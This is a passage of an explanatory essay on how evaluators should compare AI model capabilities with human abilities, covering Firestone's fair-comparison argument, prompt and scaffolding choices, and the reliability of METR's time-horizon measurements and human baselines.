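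Refusals differ for a similar reason. When a locksmith refuses to open a stranger's door, we have no reason to think she can't, because we know her trade and know that people often decline to use their skills. A model's refusal doesn't show inability either, but it also doesn't suggest that the model has the skill, because developers can train even a very weak model to refuse. However, evaluators can test a helpful-only version of the model, an option they don't have with a person.

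Finally, one success supports wider conclusions about a person than about a model. *Performance and Competence*, a blog post on an interview with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, describes his view that a person who performs one sophisticated task can probably perform many others, but that a machine's success doesn't support the same inference. The inference can fail for people too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a retired ski instructor may still know how to ski and be able to teach it when she is physically unable to ski herself. But models' abilities are much more uneven. METR expects the length of task they can manage to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of paid work. A claim that a model can do X should therefore define X closely to what the evaluators tested.

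### Firestone's argument for fair comparisons

These differences make it hard to know what a model's failure means when a person would have succeeded. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers should treat machines as psychologists treat infants and animals. An infant or animal may know something and still fail to show it because of a limitation that has little to do with the knowledge, so researchers should find a test that gets around the limitation before concluding that the knowledge is missing.

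Babies seem to expect unsupported objects to fall, even though they drop their toys as if they didn't. Psychologists tested this with puppet shows, which require no control of the hands, and found that babies looked longer at objects that floated without support. Designing a test to avoid a physical limitation can also confirm a difference between species. Chimpanzees who grow up among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, who lived with a human family. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which is better evidence that he lacked the capacity for language than a failure to speak would have been.

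Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, all with examples from image recognition:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture can make a program mislabel it, while people notice nothing. Elsayed and colleagues made programs view pictures through a model of the human retina. To turn a cat into a "dog" for these programs, the changes had to be so large that people who saw the picture briefly also took it for a dog.
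- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some programs label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These programs have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from such labels too, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
- **Give each the task that suits it.** People recognize a cropped picture until the crop falls below a certain size, and then suddenly fail. Programs seemed to get worse only gradually, but researchers had chosen the crops for people. With crops chosen for the programs, their success also fell sharply.

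Firestone identified one difference between people and models that he could not explain by a human advantage in the set-up. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, which is trivial for people, and all nine did little or no better than chance. The networks are old, so the result is not a guide to current models, but it shows that applying Firestone's method does not lead us to blame every failure on an unfair comparison.

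### Prompts, time limits and tools

By the same reasoning, a fair prompt for M can differ from the text evaluators give people. Psychologists reward children with stickers and rodents with water, because the same reward would not work for both. A programmer already knows what a hacking exercise is and how to submit the answer, but M may need an explanation or a worked example. The prompt must not supply the skill itself, which is the limit Greenblatt and colleagues drew with their French dictionary example.

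The same time limit usually constrains a person more than an AI agent. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, so they can do much more work in an hour. A model's token budget is closer to a person's working time, and setting a small one is like stopping a person halfway through a task.

Whether a model may write out its reasoning matters even more. Few people would judge a mathematician's ability by what she can do without pen and paper. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested an OpenAI model without written reasoning (CoT stands for "chain of thought"). The result was in line with an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that, without written reasoning, the model could solve maths problems that take people about 30 minutes. With reasoning and tools, it can complete tasks that take people about a working week.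 The two figures come from different tasks, so the gap is only a rough guide.

Which tools and scaffolding are fair to use in a test depends on the question it is meant to answer. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 99.9% on a puzzle benchmark with OpenAI's own scaffolding, and 62.7% with a neutral scaffold that works with any company's model. The neutral scaffold treats developers equally, but it may suit some models better than others. If the question is whether GPT-6 Astra can do the puzzles, the higher score is better evidence, as long as OpenAI's scaffolding didn't contain part of the solution.

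Firestone wanted to know whether people and machines process information alike, which is a different question from whether a machine is dangerous. If M finds flaws by trying 10,000 inputs a minute, comparing it with a human hacker is unfair, but its speed is part of the danger. An official should insist on a fair comparison mainly when someone infers from M's failure that it lacks an ability, and should care less about whether M succeeded in a human way.

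### Task length in human working time

The best-known comparison between models and people is METR's *time horizon*, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). AISI's horizons are for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, but METR's main figure is for tasks that it completes half the time. METR first pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, most of them in software, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.) It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve of this form:

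P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(β(log t − log h)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. This is the curve of the invented model Q, with demand measured by the logarithm of human time. If β is 1, with natural logarithms, the model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

METR published its latest results in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations of public models on tasks relevant to AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would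 grow about tenfold in a year.

### The quality of the human baselines

A time horizon can be no more reliable than the *human baseline*, the set of human results used to calculate it. METR's testers are professionals with an average of about five years' experience, but they are new to each project. METR thinks its measured times probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because someone doing similar work in her own job would already know the background.

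*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), measured how much such problems matter. METR averages the times of successful attempts only, so a task that three people out of five fail looks easier than it was. Taking failed attempts into account raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. People also differ in speed, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between them would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 12-hour horizon could then be about 5 hours or about 28. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts old and new models together. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also change the trend.

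Human baselines are weakest for long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that METR more often had to guess how long these tasks take humans. She gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model, as about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates.

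People's results also depend on their motivation. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses a different measure, based on where the model's results and people's results cross. The figure in its title is more than 800,000 years. But METR's testers did not have strong incentives. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on this measure would be 35.9 minutes. A number that can change this much is useless as an estimate of ability, although the post's forecast of when models would reach human level moved only from early to late 2026.

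The analysis and the choice of tasks add further uncertainty. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On the different set of tasks in *WeirdML Time Horizons*, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 37.7 hours, about three times Cotra's figure.

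### What a time horizon supports

METR gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This means that, with METR's scaffolding and token budget, GPT-5 had about an even chance of completing a self-contained software task that would take a professional new to the project that long. The figure measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the model runs, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 could work alone for that long. GPT-5 also didn't have an even chance on every such task, since it always succeeded on some and always failed on others.

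The time horizon also doesn't show that a model is as good as people at tasks of that length. METR uses the time people take to measure how difficult a task is, and doesn't compare the model's success rate with theirs. An employer who wanted to replace a programmer would need that comparison, including how often the programmer fails and what each failure costs.

Most importantly, the figure doesn't carry over to work that a computer can't check. METR recently asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged none of them good enough to use. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical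 arguments. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, although two of them lead its index of general capability.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. Faisal gives Naam's horizons for 80% success as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly 9 hours and 6 hours. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, because Naam's comparison figures start from scores on another index, not from METR's own measurements of these models. But METR has also found that its agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

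How much of this gap applies to a dangerous capability depends on the capability. A time horizon measured on automatically scored software tasks is fairly relevant to M's exploits, which are also easy to check. It is much less relevant to a plan for a biological attack, which nobody can score automatically.

### Where the human analogy holds

These differences don't affect the basic form of an ability claim. M can keep a skill while it is idle, like Aristotle's builder, or while it lacks its tools, like the tennis player without a racquet. Both human and model abilities can also be masked, and both can come in degrees.

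The comparison between human ability and model capability is weakest where an account of ability depends on choosing, promising or knowing one's own mind. Like a psychologist studying infants, an evaluator therefore can't rely on what her subject tells her. But the evaluator can repeat her test from the same starting state as often as her resources allow, which a psychologist can't do with an infant.
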